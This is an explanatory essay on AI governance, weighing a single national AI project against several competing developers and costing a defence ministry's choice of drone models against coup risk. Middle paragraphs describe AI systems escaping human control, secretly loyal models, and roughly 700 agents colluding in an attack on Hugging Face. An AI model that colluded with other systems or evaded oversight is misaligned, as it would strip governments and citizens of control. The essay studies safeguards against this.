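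The main argument against merging developers into a single project is that it would concentrate power. No other developer would have the skill to find secret loyalties in the project's models or the ability to offer comparable AI to everyone else. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, since it would have no competitors to lose customers to. It would also work more closely with the president, who can give one project far more attention than five. Even if the people in charge meant well, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Their judgement might also get worse, because very powerful people hear less criticism and face fewer consequences for ignoring it.

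Forethought calls the overall effect of merging "very unclear", but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. It says this guess could be wrong if only a single project can achieve good enough security, if regulation fails to control the race, or if China proves unable to keep up. The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from that cause below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater may reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

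Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to keep several projects for now, because they are easier to merge than a national project would be to split. A government can combine companies in an emergency, but dividing a national project would require the cooperation of whoever ran it, who by then might be too strong to compel. The drawback is that officials might have to design a merger during a crisis, so Forethought's 2026 ideas include preparing a plan in advance.

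One safer design would limit the national project to training the basic model and testing its safety. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Its charter could ban it from political lobbying. Forethought also proposes oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments, and limits on any one official's power to act alone. In 2026 it also suggested external audits and an expiry date for the project's legal authority.

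Forethought has not seen a convincing plan to stop the project from ignoring these rules once it became powerful. Giving companies the weights rather than just access might help, because they would then keep a recent model even if the project cut them off. It might also help if allied governments held copies and kept inspectors at the site. A president could expel the inspectors, but he could not arrest their employers, and everyone would see the expulsion.

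### What might go wrong with a balance

Close competition leaves developers less time for safety work. Cotra accepts this and doubts that anyone could keep several companies precisely level. The best solution is to slow them all down together, for example by requiring approval from a central body before anyone trains a much more capable model. This would help the balance as well as safety, because a lead matters less when progress is slow. But it would work only if foreign developers also slowed down or were far behind. The approving body would also become very powerful, and a president who controlled it could stop everyone except a favoured company.

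More holders also mean more people who could misuse AI or let someone steal it. After a cyberattack, the other holders can repair networks and restore records, but they cannot recall an engineered virus. A country can therefore have several holders of general-purpose AI while limiting the ability to design viruses to very few holders, supervised by several institutions. Keeping those abilities separate may be difficult, because a strong general model may be good at biology even if its developer did not intend it.

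Armed rivals may fight each other, and De Bruin found that counterweights made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars. A country can reduce this danger by keeping a single army and requiring several institutions to approve its use, because such an army can't easily go to war with itself. Other holders can still withhold a service, publish evidence or refuse to certify a false election result without having weapons. The disadvantage is that anyone who obtains all the approvals, or breaks the system that checks them, controls the whole army.

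AI systems with different owners might also work together against people. Cotra describes how this could happen if the American and Chinese armed forces both relied on AI that had escaped human control. The systems might have different aims and still cooperate to disempower both governments, as they do in AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025. An army's AI and an intelligence agency's could cooperate in the same way inside one country. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so several models may share a flaw that leads them to do this.

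Buying everything from one developer would not prevent AI systems from colluding. Copies of the same model probably have the same aims, so they would have less to bargain over. The 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. With several developers, there is at least some chance that one system lacks a fault the others share and reports them. Owners can improve that chance by training and testing their models separately, restricting private communication between the models, and giving people a readable record of their exchanges.

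A balance between holders might work and still exclude everyone else from power. Hadshar described to Qureshi a scenario in which America still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using biased AI from big technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best government payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in, without any of them needing to become sole ruler.

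AI might even make such an arrangement more stable by making a growing rival's promises believable. Hadshar thinks AI systems might be able to enforce agreements permanently, though nobody knows if this is technically possible. If they can, the holders could divide a country's resources among themselves without ever fearing betrayal.

The best reply is that holders who compete for customers will sell good AI to many people, who can use it to organise and to watch the holders. New companies could also enter the market and upset an agreement among the holders. But customers without jobs may have little money, and holders who have agreed to share power can also agree not to sell. Ordinary people need influence that does not depend on being useful to the holders. This is a strong reason to give legislatures and courts their own AI while voters can still choose who runs those institutions.

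### A defence ministry chooses its models

Suppose a defence ministry needs AI to fly its drones for the next ten years. In tests, the best model completes 95 per cent of missions. Three others, from separate developers, complete 92 per cent each. The ministry can use the best model for every drone or split the drones equally among the other three. These figures are invented to show what the choice depends on.

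The country might lose a war because its models are weaker. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a major war and the weaker models lower the chance of winning it by three percentage points, the overall risk of losing a major war rises by 0.3 percentage points.

The ministry has to weigh this against the risk of a coup. Assume each model has a 1 per cent chance of coming under a plotter's secret control, including a 0.2 per cent chance of a shared fault that gives him all the models at once. A plotter who controls a third of the drones wins if the others stop and wait, but needs two-thirds if they resist.

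| Purchase | What the other drones do | Chance that a plotter gains enough drones |
|---|---|---|
| One best model | There are no others | 1 per cent |
| Three weaker models | Stop and wait | 2.6 per cent |
| Three weaker models | Resist | 0.22 per cent |

Buying three models could therefore more than double the risk of a coup or cut it by over three-quarters, depending on the ministry's instructions to them. If the models are told to stop and wait, the ministry gets worse drones and a plotter has more ways to win. If they are told to resist, the risk of a coup falls by 0.78 points, which outweighs the extra 0.3 points of military risk unless losing a war is more than 2.6 times as bad as a coup. If the weaker models were eight points worse instead of three, the increase in military risk would about equal the fall in coup risk.

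Drones that resist might also attack by mistake. If losing a war, suffering a coup and starting a mistaken attack were equally bad, a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack over the ten years would cancel the advantage. It would be hard to make automated weapons that reliable. The ministry should therefore program the drones to refuse a plotter's orders, guard parliament and cut rebel drones off from shared fuel and communications, but to open fire only with human approval. This might not stop every plotter, so the reduction in risk would be smaller than in the table.

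The three-point gap may not last either. The lead in public rankings changes so often that another model may be the best before the ministry finishes its tests. A ministry that has already approved three models can give more work to whichever improves fastest, but it will need three sets of tests, engineers and training courses.

None of these purchases protects the country from a minister whom every model obeys. Such protection would require contracts that specify which orders the drones must refuse, and commanders for the three groups whom the minister could not dismiss alone.

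A mixed purchase might be better than either option. The ministry could use the best model for the two-thirds of its drones that face foreign enemies, and two of the weaker models for the drones near the capital. The extra military risk would fall to about 0.1 points, and a plotter who had corrupted the best model would still have to get past drones he did not control. Parliament should write the arrangement into law, because a later minister could otherwise replace the weaker models with the best one and justify the change as an upgrade.
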